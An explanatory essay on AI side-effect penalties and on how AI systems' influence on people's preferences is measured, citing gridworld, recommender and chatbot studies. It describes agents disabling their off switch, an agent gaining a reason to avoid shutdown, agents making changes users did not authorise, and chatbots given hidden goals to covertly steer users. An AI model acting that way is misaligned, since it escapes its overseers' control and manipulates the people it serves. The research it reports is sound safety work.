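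To apply this to the vase, suppose the agent loses 1 point for each action that changes what will eventually happen to it.

| Plan | Reward | Total with inaction baseline | Total with stepwise baseline and rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it off and leave it off | 50 | 32 | 49 |
| Take it off, then put it back | 50 | 45 | 48 |

Putting the vase back now costs a second point, because if the agent had done nothing at that step the vase would have survived.

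### Measuring the distance

A penalty for "position or condition of the vase" is no use to a designer who has not thought of vases. More general measures look at what the agent could still do. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y* under policy *π*, and the discount *γ_r* is at most 1. If *γ_r* is exactly 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever getting there. If it is lower, longer journeys also count as harder.

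The simplest distance is unreachability, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing its penalty.

*Relative reachability* looks at every possible state *s*, and takes the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

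d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. Take a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four states. If both vases are whole in the baseline, all four are reachable. After the agent breaks one vase, only two are, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, only one is, so the penalty is 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

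This is an improvement, but each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty. In a room with many vases, the same calculation gives a penalty of 1 − 2^(−k) for breaking *k* of them, so the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them. This might help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and his co-authors, replaces states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Each goal is a reward function, and V_r(s) is the most the agent could earn under reward function *r* starting from *s*. The distance is the average change in these amounts:

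d_AU(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|ℛ|) Σ_r |V_r(s′_t) − V_r(s_t)|

where |ℛ| is the number of goals. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one goal for each state. But the bars around the difference mean that gains count as well as losses, so an agent also pays for becoming more able to achieve things. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, count this as a bonus, since it discourages an agent from accumulating power.

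### Which combinations failed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with all three distances, varying the discount and whether gains counted as well as losses. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired. In a third gridworld, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

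| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility failed | No failures | Unreachability failed |
| Inaction | No failures | All discounted measures failed at least some of the time, as did undiscounted relative reachability when gains counted | Unreachability failed |
| Stepwise inaction | No failures | No failures | Unreachability failed |

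Undiscounted measures that count only losses avoid offsetting because the agent can always put the vase back on the belt. Taking it off therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent has no reason to put it back. Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect what the agent does.

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so those two tests mainly show whether a penalty creates a new problem. Only the box test shows whether it prevents a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues also had two advantages that someone deploying an agent in a real kitchen would lack. They gave the agents a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to, and for each penalty they chose the best of eight weights using a score that the agents never saw.

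A fourth test gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility if the penalty counted only losses. In the baseline the agent gets switched off, so staying on can only add to what it can reach. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

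### Random worlds

In a world with randomness, doing nothing can lead to different states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents earn points for creating or removing patterns, and can damage other patterns while doing so. Some levels contain "spawners", which produce new living cells at random.

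Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing distributions of states rather than single states. After an episode ends, they let the world keep running and sample 1,000 states, then do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. For each set of samples, they calculate how often each square holds each type of cell. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of frequencies, which is roughly how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A random pattern that grows back after the agent walks through it barely affects the score, but a fragile pattern that stays broken raises it. The method is slightly noisy, since two runs without an agent differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells.

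They used this only to grade agents, partly because it requires a full simulation of the world without the agent. For training they tried a penalty based on the starting state, which needed less computation, but agents again interfered, destroying spawners to stop new patterns from appearing. Large penalties made the agents so inactive that they never finished their tasks.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

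The stepwise baseline passed every gridworld test when combined with a sensible distance measure, but it assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is often false outside gridworlds. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The original inaction baseline doesn't help if the system took over from a human driver, because the car was already moving.

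An unsafe baseline can also hide smaller harms. On a winding road, a car will soon crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving it would therefore pay no penalty for spilling coffee inside, because its actions are compared with a crash. They suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline, but admit that this is hard to define without reference to the particular task. It also replaces inaction with what a competent driver does, so someone has to decide what counts as competent.

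Rollouts have a related problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent jumps, the simulated future has it do nothing afterward, so it cannot prepare to land. The penalty therefore includes a fall that would never happen.

### The door you opened

Some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent has to go shopping and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no incentive to close the door. The inaction baseline gives it that incentive because it compares the outcome with a world where the agent never acted and the door is shut.

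The inaction baseline thus gives the right result for the door but the wrong one for the belt, and the stepwise baseline does the opposite. Lindner and colleagues explain that the cases differ because opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase whole is the reason for taking it off the belt. They suggest using a causal graph to find everything that follows from reaching the goal, and letting the agent undo any other effects. This requires a definite goal, which many tasks lack.

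In 2020 Krakovna and a partly different team proposed going back to the inaction baseline and changing the reward instead. The agent would earn points for as long as the task stays done. In the vase example, suppose it gets 3 points for every step the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points once. Leaving the vase off then earns 54 points minus a penalty of 18, for a total of 36. Putting it back at step 5 earns 6 points minus a penalty of 5, for a total of 1.

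Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage done by the finished task. Many tasks have no end point. An agent that keeps earning reward after completing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The same 2020 work introduced *future-task rewards*, which the agent receives for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks. In Naiff and Goel's formula, if a task is to reach state *s*, which would take *N* steps from where the agent is and *N′* steps from the baseline, the reward is proportional to γ^max(N, N′), averaged over all possible tasks. Because the exponent is the larger of the two numbers, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been had it done nothing. In the sushi example, the person has eaten the dish in the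 baseline, so any future task that needs it is impossible there. *N′* is then infinite and the reward for that task is zero, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi.

Offsetting also gets more dangerous with time. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent may do severe harm by reversing something it did long ago, because people have made decisions that depend on the change. For example, an agent that built a bridge ten years ago should not take it down to get closer to its baseline.

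### When every action has a large impact

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until the whole state is different. Lindner and colleagues argue that any action in such a system, even an ordinary movement, leads to a world very different from the baseline. A high weight on the penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low one fails to prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as agents become able to predict more of the consequences of their actions.

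Naiff and Goel extend this to everyday life, where lifting a finger slightly changes the weather, which eventually delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a different child is born. They conclude that an impact measure should count only effects the agent can predict to some extent. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, averaged over outside disturbances. SafeLife's scoring does something similar.

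Averaging removes the noise but does not identify which of the remaining differences matter. Naiff and Goel retell an example in which an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that in a billion years this will move the planets. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Impact measures were appealing because designers would not have to specify what people care about, but Naiff and Goel conclude that any useful measure has to specify it.

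### A world arranged to suit people

One argument for using doing nothing as the baseline draws on Shah and colleagues, who point out that people have usually been living and working in a place before a robot arrives, so its present state is already "optimized for what humans want". Most random changes to a tidy house, for example, would make it worse. If this is right, leaving things alone is a reasonable substitute for knowing what people want.

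They went further and tried to infer people's preferences from the state itself. Their algorithm simulates how a person called Alice would have behaved under different preferences, and looks for the preferences most likely to have produced the room that the robot finds. An intact vase in a room where Alice could easily have knocked it over suggests that she cares about vases.

In one test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and the robot gets a reward only for standing at a door. Agents with an impact penalty let the train run down, because using up a battery counts as a side effect. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, since one battery was gone and the train was still running, and it replaced the battery. It failed when a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it,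 so the algorithm could not infer her preference from its condition, and the robot broke it. Agents with ordinary impact penalties avoided that vase.

The algorithm depends on the state being the result of somebody's preferences. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. They also suggest modelling an environment as the work of several people with different goals, but their experiments include only one person, Alice.

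When more than one person is involved, it matters whose preferences the present state reflects. In the earlier example, the factory owner chose to discharge 8 units of waste into a river carrying 26. People who fish downstream may have objected for years without any power to change that. An algorithm that assumes one person, Alice, produced the river's present state will infer that she doesn't much mind waste.

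This problem gets worse over time. In the experiments, assuming that Alice had been acting for longer gave the algorithm stronger evidence about what the robot should leave alone. That makes sense for a vase that has survived many chances to be broken, but it also means that the longer people have had to put up with a polluted river, the more they will seem to want it that way. A better model would include the reasons they couldn't change it, but the designer would already have to know those reasons.

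Simple impact penalties don't infer anything about Alice, so they avoid that mistake, but they still rely on the assumption behind it. Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty on large changes as a rough approximation of what people want from their environment, on the grounds that the environment already suits them.

### Asking an agent to repair something

Now suppose someone asks an agent to filter 10 units of waste out of the river. With an inaction baseline, the river at 26 units is at distance zero, however bad that is for the fish. If the measure counts any change, the river at 16 units is at distance 10 and stays there until the waste returns. If the agent gets its reward only once, on finishing, it can then earn more by putting the waste back. The same problem arose with the vase, because the agent that was asked to take it off the belt was also preventing a harm that would otherwise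 have happened.

Defenders of impact measures reply that the task reward can outweigh the penalty for wanted change, as in the omelette example from Krakovna and colleagues. The agent will clean the river if the reward for removing each unit of waste exceeds the resulting penalties and lasts as long as the river stays clean. A measure that counts only losses may not penalise the cleaning, since anyone could pollute the river again. But in the off-switch test, agents disabled the switch because the measure counted only losses.

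This reply works well when someone has asked for the repair, but less well for harms that nobody mentioned. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent working on another task finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. It should do so, but the penalty discourages it. The reward also has to be the right size, because one large enough to get the river cleaned might also outweigh the penalty for using a chemical that removes the waste but kills the fish.

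An agent that fixed whatever it took to be a harm could do a great deal of damage when it was wrong, so there is a case for an agent that repairs only what people ask it to repair. Doing nothing can therefore be a sensible limit on what an agent does without permission, even where it is a poor test of whether anything is wrong. Zero distance from that baseline does not mean that there is no harm. The same issue arises when researchers penalise an AI system for changing people's preferences, since some of those preferences may result from earlier manipulation.

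### Impact measures after gridworlds

The agents that people now worry about are language models that can send emails, edit code and make payments. Relative reachability in its exact form can't be applied to such an agent working in an office, because it requires comparing every pair of states and nobody can list all the states an office could be in. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was impractical beyond gridworlds.

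*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the idea of a penalty in a modified form. Overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks, each score the action that an agent proposes and a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. This has the same structure as attainable utility preservation, with the overseers' scores in place of the agent's other goals.

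They also replace the hand-picked weight with one that automatically rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. In tests on coding tasks and games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. The mathematical guarantee relies on a high enough weight making the agent always choose the baseline action. If that action is itself dangerous, as in the moving car, a higher weight makes things worse.

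Other recent work looks at individual actions without comparing the result to a world where the agent did nothing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several such methods. One replaces real tools with simulated ones so that risky actions can be detected without causing harm, another gives each action only the permissions it needs, and a third blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) returns to reachability with the narrower aim of limiting the probability that an agent ever takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, before its task ends.

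*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests side effects directly, using a norm-based baseline. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as "collateral damage". For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage sends the reply but also adds a comment to a linked internal ticket. Both actions are side effects when compared with doing nothing, but only the comment is when compared with what the user authorised. A test that checked only whether the customer got a reply would count the run as a success.

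Eleven language models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Individual models' rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These models have successors by now, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

More than half of the runs with collateral damage came from the 45 ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may not change anything until it has asked which one the user means, so here the norm is the same as doing nothing. The models made a change anyway in 38.8% of such runs, although they had been told to ask about ambiguous requests. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with collateral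 damage falls from 12.8% to 4.1%.

The results therefore depend on where the benchmark draws the line. Three people who checked a sample of the changes reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but reached no majority on others. They thought that only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks needed a question. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation halves the overall rate to 7.6%. The benchmark also measures whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did, so a helpful but unauthorised comment on a ticket counts the same as any other unauthorised change inside the organisation.

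Caution still makes agents less effective, as it did in the gridworlds. In three models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced collateral damage by 52–71% but also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points.

AI companies also address side effects in their rules for how models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says, under the heading "Control and communicate side effects", that models should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. A model asked to delete old promotional emails, for instance, might offer to archive them instead. This advice is close to relative reachability. The document also makes inaction the default when two of its most basic principles conflict.

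For most purposes, though, its baseline is an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The model must stay within that scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a broader scope would give much better results, the model should tell the user and ask for approval. A model that found a way to clean the river while doing another job would have to tell the user and wait for approval.

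## Manipulation as a departure from how people would have changed anyway

When an AI system changes what a person wants or believes, the inaction baseline is what that person would have wanted or believed without it, just as the baseline for a vase that an agent moves is where the vase would otherwise have been. Anyone who claims that a system influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?", as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts it. The answer is harder to find for people than for vases, because people change all the time, often for the better, and usually under the influence of other people. Someone who takes up sailing after a month on a video site may have done so because of the site's recommendations, or because a friend bought a boat.

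### Four elements of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It discusses baselines only under harm, but the other three need a comparison too.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if changing them raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a video site that trains its software on watch time may get the most watch time by drawing viewers into a very long series, because people dislike abandoning one they have already spent hours on. One can find the incentive by comparing that watch time with what the site could get from the same viewers if it left their habits alone.

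Judging *intent* means comparing an action with the others available to the system. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, a system intends an action only if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them by the system's own measure.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, so judging it requires a standard of awareness. People may not know how the system makes its decisions, how its makers trained it, or even that it is running. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can say, for every context, which kind of ignorance matters.

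*Harm* most obviously needs a baseline. The simplest choice is the person's initial state, so that any significant change counts as harmful. By that standard, informing readers would count as harming them. Some researchers instead define manipulation as any intentional influence, harmful or not, but that includes a mathematics tutor, whose job is to change what pupils believe. The alternative is to compare how people change with how they would have changed anyway.

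### Natural preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how far recommender systems move people's preferences away from how they would have changed anyway. A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. They define a *natural preference shift* as how a user's preferences would develop if the user knew about all the available content, could take it all in, and had full control over how their tastes changed.

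Nobody has data on such a person. As a stand-in, the researchers used a recommender that picks at random, which at least has no strategy for changing anyone. They describe this as an approximation to having no recommender at all. To estimate what it would do to users, they proposed four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user picked.
2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices, such as that people more often pick items that match their preferences.
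3. Train a neural network to infer each user's current preferences from their history, by checking how well the inferred preferences predict the next pick.
4. Simulate the user's future with a random recommender. The network predicts a pick, that pick becomes part of the history, and the process repeats.

A company can use the same method to compare the two futures before it releases a new recommender.

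### The recommender experiment

Real users' preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. After each choice, users adjusted their tastes, balancing what they already liked against what they expected the feed to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users choose more predictably when their tastes fell in either of two regions of the circle. Predictable users are easier to keep engaged, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' tastes into those regions.

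They then trained recommenders to maximise engagement, which is how well the items that users pick match their tastes at the time. A "myopic" recommender considered only the next pick. The other kind used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. Each kind also had a penalised version, which maximised

engagement by current tastes + value by initial tastes + value by natural tastes

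with equal weight on each. The last two terms take the items that users actually picked and score them by the tastes those users began with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Scored by users' | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
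| natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner had the highest engagement of the four systems, so a company that compared only engagement would have chosen it. It did this by shifting users' preferences far from where they started and concentrating them in one small region. Judged by the preferences users would have had with a random feed, what they ended up watching had negative value.

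The penalty reversed the result but reduced engagement by about 30%. The higher sum was expected, since the penalised system was trained on it. The more useful finding is that both outside standards could improve so much while most of the engagement remained. But the penalised system's picks suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it was partly serving people as they used to be. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed, and they offer the sum as a way to hedge between imperfect standards.

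Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences. With the neural network's estimates, the unpenalised reinforcement learner scored +2.05 by natural tastes, instead of the true −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, so they could help a company choose between the two. But a company that used them to check whether its existing feed was leaving people worse off would have got the wrong answer. The estimates were this far off even though the network had the correct rule linking preferences to choices, which somebody would have to guess for real users.

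### What a random feed leaves in place

A random feed removes the recommender's strategy but keeps the platform and its content. Suppose a site has nine videos about dieting for every one about cooking. A random feed will show them in that ratio, and users who adapt to what they expect to see will drift towards dieting. That drift counts as natural, so a recommender that produces the same drift gets no penalty for it. In the 2022 simulation, users' tastes also drifted under a random feed. They moved towards one of the two regions, while the trained recommenders were sending users towards the other.

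A random-feed baseline also includes the hours that people spend on the site. A teenager looking at a random feed at midnight might be asleep if there were no feed. Carroll and colleagues ask in a footnote what the absence of a recommender should mean, and list a random feed, a reverse chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. The choice depends on what someone wants to know. A random feed may suit an engineer who wants to know what the ranking software adds, but a parent who wants to know how the app has affected a child needs the comparison with no platform.

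A random feed also isn't much like what an ideal user who knows everything on offer would choose. That user might ignore nearly all of it, which a random feed makes difficult.

### Influence as any difference from inaction

The 2024 paper replaces the random feed with a general policy of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI system's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can approve of an action on Monday and object to it on Friday. The *natural reward evolution* is the set of paths that θ might take if the system did nothing, with the probability of each. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

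P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

where H is the number of time steps and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Any difference counts, however small, and whether or not the person would welcome it. This makes it a definition of influence rather than of manipulation, and a good teacher meets it as easily as a swindler does.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now doesn't want to see them, and doesn't want his future self to see them either, even if that future self would enjoy them. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants to see them always. At each step, the original Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to a conspiracy theory. The converted Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to a conspiracy theory. Over ten steps, the totals are:

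| Policy | Judged by original Bob | Judged by converted Bob | Judged by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The last column is close to how recommenders work when they use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Bob objects at the first step and is content for the other nine. By this standard, converting him is the best policy whenever there are at least three steps.

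### Holding people to what they first wanted

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But Carroll and colleagues show that this standard can fail in two ways, even though a system that ignores later preferences appears to have nothing to gain by changing them.

One problem is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the policy that best satisfies them is to keep him one. That policy would also draw him back if he lost interest, against his wishes at the time. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him from changing, he will ask for more of the same. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

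The other problem is that satisfying people's first preferences can change what they want. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he became a poet, he would hate it. By his first preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there for as long as it can, even though he is miserable.

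Left alone, the would-be poet would keep wanting to be a poet without becoming one, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones and also favour pushing him. Using natural preferences as the baseline can therefore give a system a reason to move someone away from it. One could forbid this by requiring the system to let people's preferences evolve exactly as they would have without it, but in most of the paper's examples the best it can then do is nothing.

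### Beating inaction by every self's lights

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. The most cautious is their own proposal, ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. It allows a system to influence people, but only if every self that the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

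where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, judged by θ throughout. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for one self without making it worse for another.

This rule protects Bob because doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Doing nothing is worth 100 to his original self, the most that self can get, and a single conspiracy theory would lower that value. The converted Bob would score doing nothing at −1,000, but this doesn't break the rule, because he too gets exactly what he would have gotten if nothing had been done.

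The protection comes from the baseline rather than from the unanimity. Because every self can veto departures from the baseline, the rule preserves whatever the baseline contains. Suppose the baseline were instead Bob's current feed, and that feed always showed conspiracy theories. It is worth 1,000 to the converted Bob, the most that self can get, and replacing a single video would lower it. The only policy that would pass is to keep showing conspiracy theories forever.

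Even with inaction as the baseline, the rule forbids many things people would want. In a variant of the example, Diana is lying tired on her sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to do the same next time. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so the rule forbids the nudge.

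Many people would accept the nudge to Diana and object to Bob's conversion. If they are right, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the correct answer in both cases. To separate the cases, we have to judge that Diana's preferences when energised represent her but Bob's after his conversion don't represent him, and this needs a norm-based baseline, or something close to one. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a rule that favours inaction or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

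### Removing the motive

Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to influence people, without restricting influence itself. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political views. They score each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action, so the system gains nothing by changing someone's views. The designer can base this default development on a trusted policy or on a rule about how such things usually develop, or can assume that the present state stays the same.

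In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route.

If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, this agent takes the shorter route. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, since the agent should respond to the world as it is. A recommender built on the same principle would have no incentive to turn anyone into a gambler, but it could still profit from people whom an earlier system had turned into gamblers.

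Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences does not stop it from changing them either. In a simulation where users grew fonder of whatever they saw, the method slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted somewhat even when a recommender chose items at random.

### When "natural" change was already shaped

All these methods take the rest of the world as given. A person the system leaves alone still sees advertisements and political campaigns, may still have too many or too few friends, and still uses other companies' software. The natural path includes the effects of all these.

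Suppose betting adverts would make a man noticeably keener on gambling over the next year, but a recommender fills his evenings, so he never sees them. The recommender makes him keener by the same amount at the same pace. His preferences change just as they would have without the recommender, so by the 2024 definition it had no influence on him. The inaction baseline has the same problem here as in the case of the two fires that burned down one house.

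Isolation produces the opposite mistake. Left alone, a lonely man might grow steadily more suspicious of his neighbours. A chatbot that persuades him to phone his sister changes that path, so it counts as influence, and a penalty for leaving the natural path would discourage a recommender from doing the same. Letting his suspicion grow would incur no penalty. Nobody need have intended his isolation, as someone did the betting adverts, but it affects what he comes to want just as they do.

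Earlier systems can distort the baseline's starting point as well as its path. The 2022 method learns from people who have already used other recommenders, so the "initial" preferences it protects may partly be the result of those recommenders. Under the inaction baseline, a user like Bob in the model recovers from an old feed because its effects wear off once it stops, but any lasting effects would count as part of who he is.

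Defenders can reply that natural shifts were meant only to isolate what one system adds, so other influences belong in the baseline. The 2022 paper makes a similarly modest claim, treating departures from natural shifts as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of harm. The defenders' reply is fair when someone is dividing responsibility between a recommender and an advertiser, but weaker when the same quantity becomes a training target, because the system then learns to reproduce the advertiser's effects. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the natural path might make people more polarised, or more left- or right-wing, so adopting it as the standard is an unstated political choice.

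They suggest asking people directly. Facebook could ask its users how much time they would want to spend on it next month, and recommend accordingly. One could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking beforehand gives a baseline that comes from the person rather than from a simulation, and it would let Diana sign up for nudges that she knows she will resent. Asking afterwards works less well on its own, since Bob, once converted, fully approves of the change. A company that sells advertising also has an incentive to word the question in its own favor.

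### Benchmarks for language models

Tests of chatbots mostly use a simpler baseline, what the user thought when the conversation began. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models on 1,000 scenarios in which a user asks for help with a purchase, a life decision, an emotional problem, a question about rules or a public controversy. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. The model under test receives a description of the user's weaknesses and a hidden goal that it is told never to mention. Another copy of GPT-4o then scores 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10 and the user's resistance from 0 to 1.

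For the resistance score, the judge identifies the user's stance, way of judging or emotional limits at the start, then assesses only whether and how much these shift. The judge ignores surface signs such as hesitation and counts changes in how the user perceives a risk or reasons about a decision.

This is a starting-state baseline, which suits people who came with a settled view, but the users in these scenarios came for advice. In one of the examples the researchers used to generate others, somebody close to retirement can't accept any loss of capital, doesn't understand financial products, and is torn between bank deposits and riskier investments. An honest adviser would explain the risk, which would change both how the user perceives it and how the user decides. If the instructions are read literally, that user has low resistance, and a user who learned nothing would score better.

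The resistance score fell as the total manipulation score rose (a correlation of about −0.89), which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that stronger manipulation has more effect. But the same judge produced both scores in the same answer. The simulated user also had instructions to waver with a probability of 30–60% whenever the model targeted a weakness, so part of the effect came from those instructions.

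A second experiment comes closer to a counterfactual baseline. The researchers reran the scenarios with two of the models, once with instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, and once with added pressure to secure a particular outcome, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent. Compared with the standard run, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for fostering dependence fell by 1.41 points under the benign instructions and rose by 0.70 under the added pressure. Its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 and rose by 0.36. Users resisted DeepSeek-V3.2 more under the benign instructions and less under the added pressure, but their resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed in either case.

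This method compares two conversations that the same simulated user might have had, rather than the start and end of one conversation, so ordinary learning from good advice should appear in both and cancel out. However, the standard run is a poor neutral baseline because the model already had a hidden goal in it.

### What the control group received

Experiments on people can provide a better baseline, depending on what the control group receives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by Shen and others, who found that chatbots with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term. Sabour and others found that such chatbots could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

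Smith and colleagues tested whether warnings help. Their 488 participants rated the truth of eight statements from 0 to 100, then discussed a related question with a chatbot for seven to ten messages. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards something harmful without revealing that it was doing so. For example, it could push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, a warning appeared after the chatbot's third reply, followed by labels on its manipulative messages and explanations of their tactics and hidden purpose. The other 250, the control group, talked to the same chatbot without warnings, labels or explanations.

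The control group's belief in the harmful statement rose by an average of 15.30 points, and the warned group's by 3.30. Because the warnings were randomly assigned, the 12-point difference is good evidence of their effect. It does not measure how much the manipulation changed people's beliefs, because the study had no group that talked to an honest chatbot or to no chatbot at all.

The 15.30 points are a change from participants' opening beliefs, and some of that change might have happened anyway. The software offered people topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them a second time. The figure is also not typical of manipulative chatbots, because the researchers chose the eight statements that had moved people most in the earlier study by Shen and others.

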